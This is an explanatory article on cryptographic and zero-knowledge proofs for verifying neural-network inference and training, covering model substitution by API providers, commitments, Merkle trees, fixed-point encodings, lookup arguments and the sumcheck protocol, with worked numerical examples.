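# Cryptographic proofs about model training and inference

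## What is to be proved, and the basic tools

Cryptographic proofs about model training and inference let the operator of a neural network give outsiders mathematical evidence about a computation they did not watch. The computation may be one answer from a chatbot or the months of processing that produced the chatbot. The operator keeps the network's internal numbers and training data private, and the outsider runs a program that accepts or rejects the operator's claim. Much of the underlying cryptography dates from the 1980s, but its use in machine learning is more recent. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) begins its account in June 2017.

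### The model behind the answer

Most customers reach a large language model through an API, an interface through which their software sends a prompt to a provider's computers and gets a reply. The customer pays for a named model but "receives text and nothing else" (Solberg 2026, *Sable*). A smaller model may have written the text. The provider may have stored the model's numbers at lower precision than advertised, which saves money but reduces quality somewhat, or stopped the answer early. Parties other than the provider may also interfere. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services that secretly swap in another model to save money, and attackers who tamper with the text on its way to the user.

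Substitution does seem to happen. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", third-party services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in use in 187 academic papers and audited three of them closely. On a medical exam benchmark, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the three resellers. Eleven of 24 endpoints (45.83%), where an endpoint is one named model at one service, failed a test that tries to recognise a model from its answers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a match with some other model supports the suspicion of a swap but does not prove it.

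Ordinary commercial hosts have a milder version of the problem. *Model Equality Testing* compared samples from 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024 with samples from Meta's released weights for four Llama models, and 11 endpoints produced a different distribution of text. The cause could be deliberate cost-cutting, an undisclosed watermark, or undisclosed fine-tuning.

To run such tests themselves, customers need a trustworthy copy of the model to compare against. *From Models to Services* (2026) notes that with a closed model, a customer can only compare the API's current behaviour with its past behaviour, which may reveal a change but cannot establish which model was originally there. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* goes further and calls software-only detection "fundamentally unreliable" because tests on text take many queries and miss subtle substitutions.

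Regulators face the same difficulty with training, because they rely on the developer's report of the data and safeguards it used. *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri, 2025) observes that such documents are self-declared, that audits depend on what the developer selected, and that outsiders often cannot re-test a proprietary model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) gives two examples of failures that could go unnoticed: a fine-tuning service that skips part of the customer's data, and a training pipeline that omits the privacy protections its operator declared.

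### Inference and training in outline

A neural network is a long formula containing adjustable numbers called weights. A large language model has billions of them. The formula is arranged in layers, each of which typically multiplies the numbers it receives by matrices of weights, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

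Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the software picks the next token, either the highest-scoring one or one drawn at random, weighted by the scores. It appends that token to the text and repeats, so a reply of 500 tokens takes roughly 500 passes. Running a trained model this way is called inference. Solberg writes it as y = F(W, x, r), where W is the weights, x the prompt, y the reply and r a seed that fixes the random draws. The seed matters because a provider that chose r after seeing the prompt could try many seeds and send whichever reply it liked.

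Training sets the weights. The software runs a batch of examples through the network and measures the error. It then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This is one gradient step, and a large training run consists of a great many of them. From time to time the developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights at that moment. Fine-tuning continues the same process from an existing model, usually with much less data.

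### Prover and verifier

The prover makes a claim about a computation, and the verifier checks it. Scaramuzza and colleagues give the example of a public office that grants a benefit to anyone whose income is below $30,000. The applicant is the prover, and she wants to show the office, which is the verifier, that she qualifies without disclosing her income.

A usable proof system needs completeness, which means that the check succeeds if the claim is true and the applicant follows the protocol. It also needs soundness, which means that a false claim passes only with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means that the office learns nothing beyond the truth of the claim, so it cannot tell an income of $29,000 from one of $4,000. Succinctness means that the proof is short and that checking it takes far less work than repeating the computation. This is unnecessary for comparing two numbers,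 but it matters for a large language model because a customer who rents one probably can't repeat its computation. A zkSNARK combines all four properties in a single message from prover to verifier.

A proof system can be sound without being zero-knowledge. Solberg's Sable, a system for proving language-model inference, has a soundness error of 2^-103, about one in 10^31, but it is not zero-knowledge, so its proofs reveal some information about the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a model's secret weights. He therefore offers Sable for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

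In the usual notation, the prover shows that it knows a secret w for which C(x, w) = y. Here x is the public input (the $30,000 threshold), w is the witness (the applicant's income), y is the public result ("true"), and C is the computation, written as additions and multiplications over a finite field. A finite field is a finite set of numbers with exact addition, multiplication and division. For example, arithmetic modulo 7 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 7, so 5 + 4 = 2. Because 3 × 5 = 1, dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Real systems use much larger primes. Sable uses 2^31 − 2^24 + 1, a little over two billion, so each number fits in a machine word.

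Taken literally, the proof in the income example shows only that the applicant knows *some* number below 30,000, as everyone does. It is meaningful only if it concerns the particular number on her tax record. The problem is worse for neural networks, because for almost any prompt and any reply, some set of weights would produce that reply. The provider therefore has to commit to a particular set of weights first.

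### Commitments and Merkle trees

A commitment binds someone to particular data, and the simplest commitments use a hash function. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string, in this case 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a collision, meaning two different files with the same hash.

To commit to a message m, the prover picks a random string s, publishes the hash H(m, s), and keeps m and s secret. Later it opens the commitment by revealing m and s, which anyone can check by recomputing the hash. The commitment is binding because opening it to a different message would require a collision in H. It is also hiding, because an outsider who guesses m cannot confirm the guess without s.

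Hashing an entire model this way is binding but clumsy, since to show a single weight the prover would have to hand over all of them. A Merkle tree fixes this. Suppose that the weights form four blocks, w1 to w4. The prover hashes each block, hashes the results in pairs, and hashes once more:

```
                root = H(h12, h34)
               /                  \
      h12 = H(h1, h2)        h34 = H(h3, h4)
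       /         \            /         \
  h1 = H(w1)  h2 = H(w2)  h3 = H(w3)  h4 = H(w4)
```

The prover publishes only the root. When the verifier asks for the third block, the prover sends w3 along with two hashes, h4 and h12. The verifier computes h3 from w3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34, and compares the result with the published root. To pass off a different third block, the prover would need other inputs that lead to the same root, which would require a collision somewhere along the path. The number of hashes per opening grows very slowly with the number of leaves. A tree with 2^30 leaves, about a billion, needs 30 hashes per opening, or 960 bytes with SHA-256.

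This plain tree is binding but does not reliably hide the data in its leaves. In the example, the verifier also received h4. If w4 were a single 8-bit weight, the verifier could hash all 256 possible values and find the one that matched h4. Adding a fresh random string to each leaf prevents this. Solberg omits these strings so that anyone with the open weights can recompute the root and confirm which model it belongs to.

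A prover can commit to a computation as well as to weights. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Jois, Kayman and Ozdemir (2026) describe a protocol in which the prover puts the intermediate values of a run into a Merkle tree and opens a few of them, along random paths from the output back to the input. This takes milliseconds instead of the minutes needed for a full proof, but the argument relies on statistical regularities of neural networks, which Jois and colleagues tested on a small image classifier and on Llama-2-7B.

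Spot checks alone are weak because they can easily miss a small number of false entries. If a cheater falsifies 1% of the entries and the verifier opens 100 at random, the cheater escapes with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 1,000 openings, the figure falls to about 0.004%. But a cheater who needs to change only one entry in a billion will nearly always escape. Full proof systems address this by encoding the data as polynomials, so that a single wrong value changes the encoding almost everywhere. They rely mainly on the sumcheck protocol and polynomial commitments to do this.

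### Removing the conversation

Random checks work only if the prover cannot predict them. In an interactive proof, the prover commits first, and the verifier then sends random challenges. This exchange is awkward for a provider to repeat with each of millions of customers. A record of it is also poor evidence for anyone else, because the two sides could have agreed on the challenges beforehand.

The Fiat-Shamir transform replaces each random challenge with a hash of everything the prover has sent so far, which reduces the exchange to one message that anyone can check later. Any change to the commitment changes the challenge unpredictably, so the prover cannot prepare for it. Scaramuzza and colleagues note that the usual security proofs idealise the hash function as perfectly random.

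A live verifier catches a failed attempt, but a prover working alone can fail in private, change some harmless detail and hash again. The 0.004% error rate from the example above would then give little protection, because a cheater would need about 23,000 tries on average, which a computer can make quickly. This is why error rates like Sable's 2^-103 are so low.

### Other kinds of evidence

Solberg lists cryptographic proofs as one of four kinds of evidence for inference. Someone checking a proof has to trust mathematical assumptions, such as the difficulty of finding collisions, and the correctness of the checking program, but not the provider or a chip maker. The drawback is that proofs are slow to make. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute the same tokens.

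In re-execution, someone else runs the computation again. *EigenAI* (2026) describes two versions. In one, several machines answer the same query and the majority answer is accepted. In the other, everyone accepts a result unless a challenger demands a re-run, and an operator caught cheating faces a financial penalty. The checker must trust that enough of the parties re-running the computation are honest. One honest party is enough under refereed delegation, where a referee re-runs only the first step on which the parties disagree. But all of these parties need the model's weights.

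Statistical fingerprints take less computation than cryptographic proofs. One method, TOPLOC, records a compact summary of the numbers inside the network during a run. A verifier who has the model then compares that summary with its own run, allowing for small rounding differences between machines. This check requires trusting whoever holds the reference weights and assuming that no computation smaller than the real run would produce a matching summary.

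In hardware attestation, the processor measures the software it loads and signs the result, and a client compares the signed measurement with the fingerprint published for the source code. Anyone relying on the attestation must trust the chip and its maker. They must also trust the attested software, because attestation identifies the software but does not show whether it is any good. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes two recent failures that had little to do with the chips. At the provider Phala, the breached server was running in a developer bypass mode. At NEAR AI, between 6 and 8 November 2026, an attacker ran malicious code by combining a flaw in the model-serving software inside the protected machine with a bug in the company's own proxy.

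*FlashProve-Next* (2026), which proposes its own cryptographic scheme, argues that none of the alternatives suits a single closed provider serving the public. Customers don't have the weights, so they can't re-run the model or compare fingerprints. Attestation ties the service to particular confidential-computing chips, and a receipt signed by the provider requires customers to trust the party under suspicion. This seems right for the public, but re-execution and fingerprints may well be the sensible choice for an auditor with lawful access to the weights.

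### Four statements one might want proved

The simplest statement to prove is that a particular model gave a particular answer. This means that the weights behind a published commitment, applied to a given prompt and seed, produce that answer. Proving this about one computation does not show that the model is accurate or safe.

A buyer or regulator may care more about whether a model has a particular property, such as 90% accuracy on an agreed test set. Peng and colleagues call this verifiable testing. The prover has to fix the test set as well as the weights, or it could choose the test questions after seeing the results.

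The statement that *this training run took place* covers far more computation. The full claim is that the declared procedure, applied to committed data and committed starting weights, produced the final weights step by step. Xia and colleagues also describe narrower claims about training, for example that every step of a privacy-preserving method limited each example's influence and added the promised noise.

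Last, someone may want to know whether *this data was or was not used*. Showing that a record belongs to a committed dataset takes one Merkle opening. Showing that a record was not used is harder, because it requires an argument about the whole dataset and evidence that the training run used only that dataset.

Commitments connect these statements. If a regulator has a proof that the model with a given root passed a safety test, and a customer has a proof that the model with the same root wrote the reply she received, then the tested model is the one that answered her. If the roots differ, the proofs may be about different models, even though both are valid.

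## Writing a neural network as equations over a finite field

Chips that run neural networks compute in floating point, which stores a number as in scientific notation, with a sign, a limited number of significant digits and an exponent. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main machine-learning libraries, use a 32-bit version by default. Large language models usually run at 16 or 8 bits. After each operation, the chip rounds the result to a number it can store. In the 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has too few digits to store 16,777,217. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 16,777,216 unchanged, while adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218.

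Finite-field arithmetic never rounds and has no measure of how close two values are. A proof system tests whether equations hold exactly, so a computation with an error in the last digit fails just as one with a large error does. To prove something about a neural network, one can either replace its floating-point numbers with integers, as nearly every system does, or write the chip's rounding rules as equations.

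### Fixed-point numbers and rescaling

In a fixed-point encoding, every real number is multiplied by a chosen scale and rounded to an integer. Take a scale of 16 and the prime p = 2^31 − 1 = 2,147,483,647:

```
 1.5   × 16 =  24
-0.75  × 16 = -12

 24 × -12   = -288     stored as p - 288 = 2,147,483,359
-288 / 16   =  -18     stands for -18/16 = -1.125
```

By convention, the upper half of the field represents negative numbers. The product includes the scale of 16 twice, so the prover divides by 16 to return to the usual encoding. The result represents −1.125, which is 1.5 times −0.75.

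That division came out even, but most don't. The encoded numbers 25 and 13 have the product 325, and 325/16 lies between 20 and 21. Ordinary integer division would drop the fraction. Division in the field instead gives the element that yields 325 when multiplied by 16, which happens to be 671,088,660. This is useless as an approximation of 20.3. Gold, Freiberg and colleagues (2025), in *JSTprove*, a toolkit for proving small image classifiers, use the standard remedy. The prover supplies a quotient q and a remainder r, and the proof checks that

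325 = 16q + r, with 0 ≤ r ≤ 15.

The correct values are q = 20 and r = 5. Without the range check on r, a prover could also satisfy the equation with q = 1,000 and r = −15,675.

Checking the remainder alone isn't enough either. Suppose the prover claims q = 134,217,748 and r = 4. Then 16q + r = 2,147,483,972 = p + 325, which equals 325 modulo p. The remainder is in range and the equation holds, but the quotient represents more than eight million when the right answer is about 1.25. A range check on q prevents this. More generally, an equation in the field implies the same equation between integers only if both sides are too small to wrap around the modulus. Honest runs pass with or without the range check on q, so ordinary testing won't reveal that it is missing.

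Wrap-around is a constant risk in small fields. Sable's modulus is about 2^31, while a sum of 2^15 products of 8-bit integers can reach 2^29 and the total inside a softmax (explained below) can reach 2^30. Solberg therefore proves bounds for every equation and works through some of the cheats they prevent. For example, without these bounds, a row of numbers whose squares sum to 130,050 could pass through normalization as though the sum were about 2, because 130,050 × 2^14 exceeds Sable's prime by only 32,767. The language-model systems zkLLM and zkGPT use primes of about 255 bits, large enough to hold any intermediate value, but each number then takes several machine words and arithmetic is slower.

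Bounds can also stop an honest prover, who can't produce a valid proof if a value leaves its permitted range. This seems to be rare on ordinary text. Solberg ran three models over 296,960 tokens of WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia articles, without any such failure.

### Range checks and ReLU by bits

To prove that r lies between 0 and 15, the prover can supply four numbers, d0 to d3, and show that each satisfies d(d − 1) = 0, which holds only when d is 0 or 1. It then shows that r = d0 + 2·d1 + 4·d2 + 8·d3.

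The same trick works for ReLU, a non-linear function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Adding 128 to a signed 8-bit value and writing the result in binary gives a leading bit of 0 if the value is negative and 1 otherwise. For example, −18 becomes 110, or 01101110, and 18 becomes 146, or 10010010. Multiplying the original value by the leading bit gives the ReLU. Gold and colleagues reuse the bits from the preceding rescaling step, so a ReLU that follows a matrix product needs no second decomposition.

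Modulo 2^31 − 1, zero has two 31-bit expansions, all zeros and all ones, because thirty-one ones represent the modulus itself. A prover could choose whichever was to its advantage. To prevent this, Hao, Chen and colleagues, in *Scalable Zero-knowledge Proofs for Non-linear Functions in Machine Learning*, add a check that the bits represent a number below the modulus.

The larger drawback is the number of values and equations this method adds. A 20-bit range check adds 20 values to the witness and 21 equations, and a network needs an enormous number of these checks. Splitting values into bits also doesn't help much with GELU and SiLU, the smooth alternatives to ReLU used in most language models, because they involve exponentials and similar functions.

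### Lookup tables

A table can list a function's inputs next to its outputs. The prover then shows that each pair it used is a row of the table. In *NanoZK*, Zhaohui Wang (2026) uses tables of 65,536 rows, one for each 16-bit input, and measures a mean relative error of 0.026% for GELU. The verifier has to know the table independently. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that a prover who could choose the table could change which function is computed.

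Checking millions of lookups one at a time would be slow. A logarithmic-derivative lookup, or LogUp, checks them together through one identity between fractions:

Σᵢ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σᵥ m(v)/(Z − v)

On the left, the aᵢ are the values the network used. On the right, v runs over the table, and m(v) counts how often the network used v. Suppose the table holds 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the network used 1, 3 and 3. Both sides then equal 1/(Z − 1) + 2/(Z − 3). If the prover includes a 5, the left side gains the term 1/(Z − 5), and no choice of counts on the right can produce it. The verifier picks Z at random after the prover has committed to the values and counts. Two different expressions of this kind agree at only a few values of Z, so if the two sides differ, the check almost certainly fails.

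The name comes from calculus, where the derivative of the logarithm of a product is a sum of such fractions. Switching from products to sums helps because the sumcheck protocol checks sums efficiently. For a table of pairs, the verifier draws another random number ρ, and both sides replace each pair (x, y) with x + ρy.

zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, has a version called tlookup for tensors, the large arrays of numbers that pass between layers. As *VRMaaS* (2026) describes it, the prover first pads its D values with copies of one table entry until D is a multiple of N, the table size. The padding is harmless because it only raises the count of a legitimate entry. With sᵢ for the values, tⱼ for the table entries and a random challenge β, the identity becomes

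Σᵢ 1/(β + sᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(β + tⱼ).

*VeriLoRA* (2025), which applies tlookup to fine-tuning, writes the fractions as Aᵢ = 1/(β + sᵢ) and Bⱼ = 1/(β + tⱼ). The prover has to show that Aᵢ(β + sᵢ) = 1 and Bⱼ(β + tⱼ) = 1 for every i and j, and that ΣAᵢ = ΣmⱼBⱼ. One more random number combines these claims into a single sumcheck.

LogUp can miss cheating in a small field. If a prover uses the same illegitimate value a exactly p times, its fractions add up to p/(Z − a), which is zero modulo p, so the check doesn't detect it. With a 255-bit prime, nobody could make that many lookups. But Solberg's proof for one sequence of 16,384 tokens contains about 7 × 10^11 lookups, hundreds of times his prime, so he splits them into batches of at most 2^30. He also draws the random challenges from a larger extension of the field, with about 2^124 elements, to keep accidental agreement unlikely.

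Table size is the other limit, because a table of every possible input for a 61-bit prime would have about 2^61 rows. Hao and colleagues split the input into digits and use a small table for each. Peng and colleagues give 5 to 12 bits as typical digit sizes. Exponentials suit this method well because e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b, so two 256-row tables and one multiplication can replace a table of 65,536 rows.

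Softmax combines several of these steps. It takes the exponential of each score in a row and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials, which gives positive proportions that add up to one. The prover typically subtracts the row's largest score from every score, looks up the exponentials, adds them, and proves the division with a remainder or a looked-up reciprocal.

Normalization divides each number in a row by the row's root mean square. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Yunxiao Wang, 2025) uses whole-number inequalities to prove that the square root is correct. For the row (3, −4, 12, 0), the squares sum to 169 = 4 × 42 + 1, so the mean square is 42 with remainder 1. The method adds 1 to the mean square for numerical stability, giving 43, and accepts 6 as the root because 6² ≤ 43 < 7². Other systems look up the reciprocal of the square root once per row.

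### Cheap and expensive operations

On a GPU, matrix products account for most of the arithmetic and a ReLU takes very little time. In a proof, additions take almost no work, and the structure of a matrix product makes it much easier to check than to compute. Yunxiao Wang's method encodes the product of an a × n matrix and an n × b matrix with on the order of an + nb constraints, where a direct encoding would take anb. Comparing (which a ReLU requires), rounding and dividing take a lot of work to prove because each one adds values to the witness and needs range checks or lookups.

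Liang and colleagues timed the individual operations for four models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights on an A100 GPU, using synthetic inputs of 512 tokens. The times added up to 41 to 59 seconds per model.

| Operation | Proving time |
|---|---|
| Weight matrices, including the output layer | 4.1–6.0 s |
| Matrix products inside attention | 4.6–10.3 s |
| Normalization | 2.6–3.1 s |
| Activation functions such as SiLU | 3.0–5.0 s |
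| Softmax | 56–64% of the total |

Softmax dominates because attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, computes a score for every pair of tokens. One of the models, OPT-1.3B, has 32 attention heads, so each layer produces 32 × 512 × 512 scores, or about 8.4 million. Each score goes through several lookups. Doubling the length of the text would quadruple the number of scores.

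The number of rescaling steps also depends on where they are placed. JSTprove rescales and range-checks every product in a matrix multiplication. Sable gives each row and column a single scale, adds up the exact products, then rounds once. For a sum of 5,120 products, the width of Qwen2.5-32B, that means one rounding step instead of 5,120.

### Compiling a network

Developers rarely write these equations by hand. The most general approach compiles the whole network into one circuit for an existing proof system. Halo2, a popular one, arranges the computation as a large grid of values, with equations that the rows must satisfy and lookups into fixed tables. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022) encoded the image classifier MobileNetv2 this way, with a special equation for dot products and a single step that combines rescaling with non-linear functions. ZKML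 later automated the translation from TensorFlow and handled a reduced version of GPT-2. EZKL starts from ONNX, a common format for exchanging trained models. According to *Trust the Process* (2024), EZKL reduces more than 100 ONNX operations to about 20 before building the circuit.

These tools are convenient, but the circuits get large quickly. On a laptop with 36 GB of memory, JSTprove took 44 minutes to compile a classifier with 1.8 million weights, although each proof then took 27 seconds. At 3.2 million weights, the compiler ran out of memory. In Zhaohui Wang's tests, EZKL took 19.3 seconds for one feed-forward layer of width 64, while the smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768.

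A zero-knowledge virtual machine proves that a processor executed a program correctly, instruction by instruction. It works for any program that compiles for that processor, so nobody has to design a circuit. This is inefficient for neural networks because the proof must also cover the memory reads, address calculations and loop counters that accompany each multiplication in a matrix product. Splitting a matrix product into instructions also obscures the structure that allows it to be checked with little computation. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) keeps the lookup-based method of one such machine, Jolt, but replaces the processor's instructions with operations on whole tensors.

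Specialised systems such as zkLLM, zkGPT and Sable have a separate protocol for each type of layer, and link them by requiring that one layer's proved output be the next layer's input. This is the most efficient approach for large models, but new architectures require additional work. To cover Qwen3, Solberg had to define and bound integer versions of two further components. *ZKTorch* (2025) tries to combine some of this efficiency with the flexibility to support new architectures, by compiling common operations into basic blocks that each have their own proof. It counts only 61 distinct operations across the edge-device models of the MLPerf benchmark, so a fairly small library of blocks can cover many models.

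### What quantization costs in accuracy

The integer network differs slightly from the original and generally performs a little worse. Solberg compared Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B with the 16-bit original and with two 8-bit versions like those providers already deploy. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K is a set of school math problems.

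| Version | Perplexity | Same top token as original | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 5.151 | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| 8-bit floating point | 5.186 | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| 8-bit integer (SmoothQuant) | 5.231 | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable | 5.580 | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The losses on the two tests are modest, but the 8.3% rise in perplexity is several times the rise for the ordinary 8-bit versions. According to figures Solberg cites for FlashProve, Anthropic's system, the top token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Those figures are for a different model, Llama 4 Maverick, so they can't be used to rank the two systems.

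Zhaohui Wang reports that replacing the non-linear functions with 16-bit tables has a far smaller effect, changing perplexity by less than 10^-4 on GPT-2-sized models and TinyLLaMA. Solberg's experiments suggest why. When he swapped Sable's integer softmax for a floating-point one, accuracy did not improve, and a more precise SiLU made no clear difference either. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for the queries and keys, which attention multiplies to get its scores, removed 37% of the perplexity gap. So the problem is probably the precision of the numbers entering the matrix products, not the tables. Solberg estimates that proving a version with 12-bit queries and keys would take 1.3 times as long at 4,096 tokens and 1.68 times as long at 16,384.

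### Proving floating-point arithmetic itself

Proving the original floating-point computation would avoid the accuracy loss and let the provider keep its existing software, but each floating-point operation involves several bit-level steps. To add two numbers, a chip compares their exponents, shifts one number to line up the digits, adds, shifts the result back into standard form and rounds it. In a proof, each of these steps needs range checks or lookups, whereas a fixed-point addition is a single field addition. *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference* calls floating point "extremely expensive to emulate" in a prime field.

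According to the survey *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), Mystique, a system from 2021, supports the standard floating-point format. It converts between field elements and individual bits, and runs the steps that are awkward to express in field arithmetic as circuits of logic gates. Hao and colleagues identify these conversions and circuits as the main bottleneck in non-linear layers, and report that their lookup-based method runs 50 to 179 times faster. Their comparison covers non-linear functions, not floating-point addition, but it gives an idea of how slow bit-level work is.

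*FlashProve-Next* gives up exactness instead. The provider runs its normal 16-bit or 8-bit software and records the inputs and outputs of each block of computation. The proof recomputes a random sample of blocks from their recorded inputs and checks that each recorded output differs from the recomputed one by no more than the rounding error the operation could have caused. Because every check starts from the recorded inputs, errors don't build up from layer to layer. In calibration tests on five models, the method rejected none of about 1.85 million honest matrix blocks.

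Proving is still slow, at 450 seconds of GPU time for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. The guarantee is also much weaker than an exact proof's. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. Lowering that threshold to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Some shortcuts also stay within the rounding tolerance. On Qwen3-4B with 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, ignoring the least important earlier tokens in attention could save 34–55% of the computation without pushing any output out of range, or 19–37% if the proof also checked the softmax totals.

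## Checking matrix products with the sumcheck protocol

Multiplying two n × n matrices in the usual way takes n³ multiplications, but checking the answer takes only about n². This difference is a large part of why proofs about big networks are feasible.

### Freivalds' check

Suppose a prover claims that C = AB, where all three are n × n matrices. In Freivalds' check, the verifier picks a random vector x and compares Cx with A(Bx). This takes three matrix-vector products, each with n² multiplications. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, that is about 3 million multiplications, compared with about a billion to compute AB directly.

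The product of A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] is C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]]. For x = (2, 5), Bx is (40, 54), and both Cx and A(Bx) are (148, 336). If the prover had sent 51 instead of 50, Cx would be (148, 341), which does not match A(Bx). A false C passes this check only if x cancels the error, which happens with probability at most 1/p when the verifier draws the entries of x uniformly and independently from a field with p elements.

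The drawback is that the verifier needs the whole of C. In a neural network, C is usually an intermediate result that is passed to the next layer. Sending every such matrix would take a lot of data and reveal information about the weights. *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* (Thaler, 2013) describes a protocol that treats matrices as polynomials and checks a product without the verifier needing the whole of C.

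### Multilinear extensions

Number the rows and columns of A with 0 and 1 instead of 1 and 2. The following polynomial then gives the entry in row x and column y:

Ã(x, y) = (1 − x)(1 − y)·1 + (1 − x)y·2 + x(1 − y)·3 + xy·4 = 1 + 2x + y

For example, Ã(1, 0) = 3, the bottom-left entry. The formula also gives values for rows and columns that the matrix doesn't have, such as Ã(3, 5) = 12.

This polynomial is the multilinear extension of A. "Multilinear" means that no variable is raised to a power above one, and only one such polynomial fits any given matrix. For larger matrices, the extension has one variable for each bit of the row and column numbers in binary, so a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix needs 20 variables.

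Changing a single entry of the matrix changes the extension almost everywhere. By the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, the extensions of two different matrices agree on at most a fraction m/p of points, where m is the number of variables. A verifier can therefore compare two large matrices by comparing their extensions at one random point.

### The sumcheck protocol

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published the sumcheck protocol in 1992. It concerns a polynomial g in v variables, with degree at most d in each. The prover claims that H is the sum of g(b₁, …, bᵥ) over all 2^v ways of setting the variables to 0 or 1.

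1. The prover sends a polynomial g₁(X) in one variable. If the prover is honest, this is the same sum with the first variable left open as X.
2. The verifier checks that g₁ has degree at most d and that g₁(0) + g₁(1) = H. It then picks a random field element r₁ and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that g₁(r₁) equals the sum of g(r₁, b₂, …, bᵥ), which has half as many terms.
3. The two parties repeat this for each remaining variable.
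4. After v rounds, there is nothing left to sum. The verifier obtains the single value g(r₁, …, rᵥ) and compares it with the last claim.

If H is false, the true g₁ fails the addition check, so a cheating prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d points, so with probability at least 1 − d/p the random r₁ leads to another false claim. The prover can cheat successfully only if the two polynomials agree at the random point in at least one of the v rounds, so the soundness error is at most vd/p. The degree check is essential because a polynomial of very high degree could match the true one at nearly every point and still have false values at 0 and 1.

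### Thaler's protocol modulo 101

For matrices, the extension of the product satisfies

C̃(x, z) = Σ Ã(x, y)·B̃(y, z), summed over y = 0 and y = 1.

Sumcheck can verify sums of this form. In the example above, B̃(y, z) = 5 + 2y + z and C̃(x, z) = 19 + 24x + 3z + 4xz. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

The verifier picks row 3 and column 2 at random and computes C̃(3, 2) = 121, which is 20 modulo 101. The prover has to show that the sum on the right is also 20. It sends the round polynomial

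Ã(3, y)·B̃(y, 2) = (7 + y)(7 + 2y) = 49 + 21y + 2y².

The values at 0 and 1 are 49 and 72, which add up to 121, as required. The verifier then picks y = 5, where the polynomial gives 204, or 2 modulo 101. To check this, it needs only one value of each extension, Ã(3, 5) = 12 and B̃(5, 2) = 17. Their product is 204, so the verifier accepts.

The protocol is closely related to Freivalds' check. Choosing row 3 combines the two rows of A into the vector (7, 8), and choosing column 2 combines the columns of B into (7, 9). The claim is that the dot product of these vectors, 7·7 + 8·9, is 121. Sumcheck lets the verifier check this claim without handling the vectors. It takes one round for these two-entry vectors and would take ten for vectors with 1,024 entries.

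Now suppose the prover claims that the last entry of C is 51. This raises the value at row 3 and column 2 by 3 × 2 = 6, from 20 to 26. The honest round polynomial's values at 0 and 1 still add up to 20, so the prover can't use it. It could instead send 52 + 21y + 2y², whose values at 0 and 1 are 52 and 75. These add up to 127, which is 26 modulo 101. But at y = 5 the new polynomial gives 207, which is 5 modulo 101, while 12 × 17 is still 2, so the verifier rejects.

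A smarter cheater would add 89(y − 5)(y − 6) to the honest polynomial. The result still passes the addition check and equals the honest polynomial at y = 5 and y = 6, so the cheat works for 2 of the 101 possible challenges. There is also a roughly 2% chance that the random row or column is 0, in which case the false entry doesn't affect the claim. The total error of nearly 4% would be unacceptable, but it is this high because the field is tiny. With 1,024 × 1,024 matrices and the prime p = 2^61 − 1, the same reasoning gives an error of at most 40/p, or about 2 in 10^17.

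The prover spends very little of its time on the proof. Thaler measured 2.17 seconds for an ordinary 1,024 × 1,024 integer matrix multiplication and 9.11 seconds for the same multiplication in the field, to which the proof added 0.03 seconds. Checking took 0.67 seconds, mostly because the verifier still had to read the matrices. The prover can compute the product by any method, including fast GPU software, because the proof is computed only from the input matrices and their product.

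### From one product to a whole network

In the example, the verifier ended up with one value of A and one value of B to check. If A holds a layer's weights and B holds the previous layer's outputs, then B's value, 17, is a claim about those outputs. Another sumcheck can reduce it to a claim about the layer before that, and so on back to the input. The proof runs backwards because the verifier knows the prompt and the reply, but none of the values in between.

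Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced this method, now known as the GKR protocol, in 2008 for any layered circuit of additions and multiplications. Each layer gets its own sumcheck, over a polynomial that describes which outputs of the previous layer feed which gates. A layer with multiplications typically leaves the verifier with claims about two points of the previous layer, and a random combination merges these into one.

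Chaining the proofs can greatly reduce communication. Thaler gives the example of finding the diameter of a network with a million nodes, which is the largest distance between any two of them. The computation multiplies million-by-million matrices. Sending even one of these would take terabytes, whereas the chained proof takes kilobytes.

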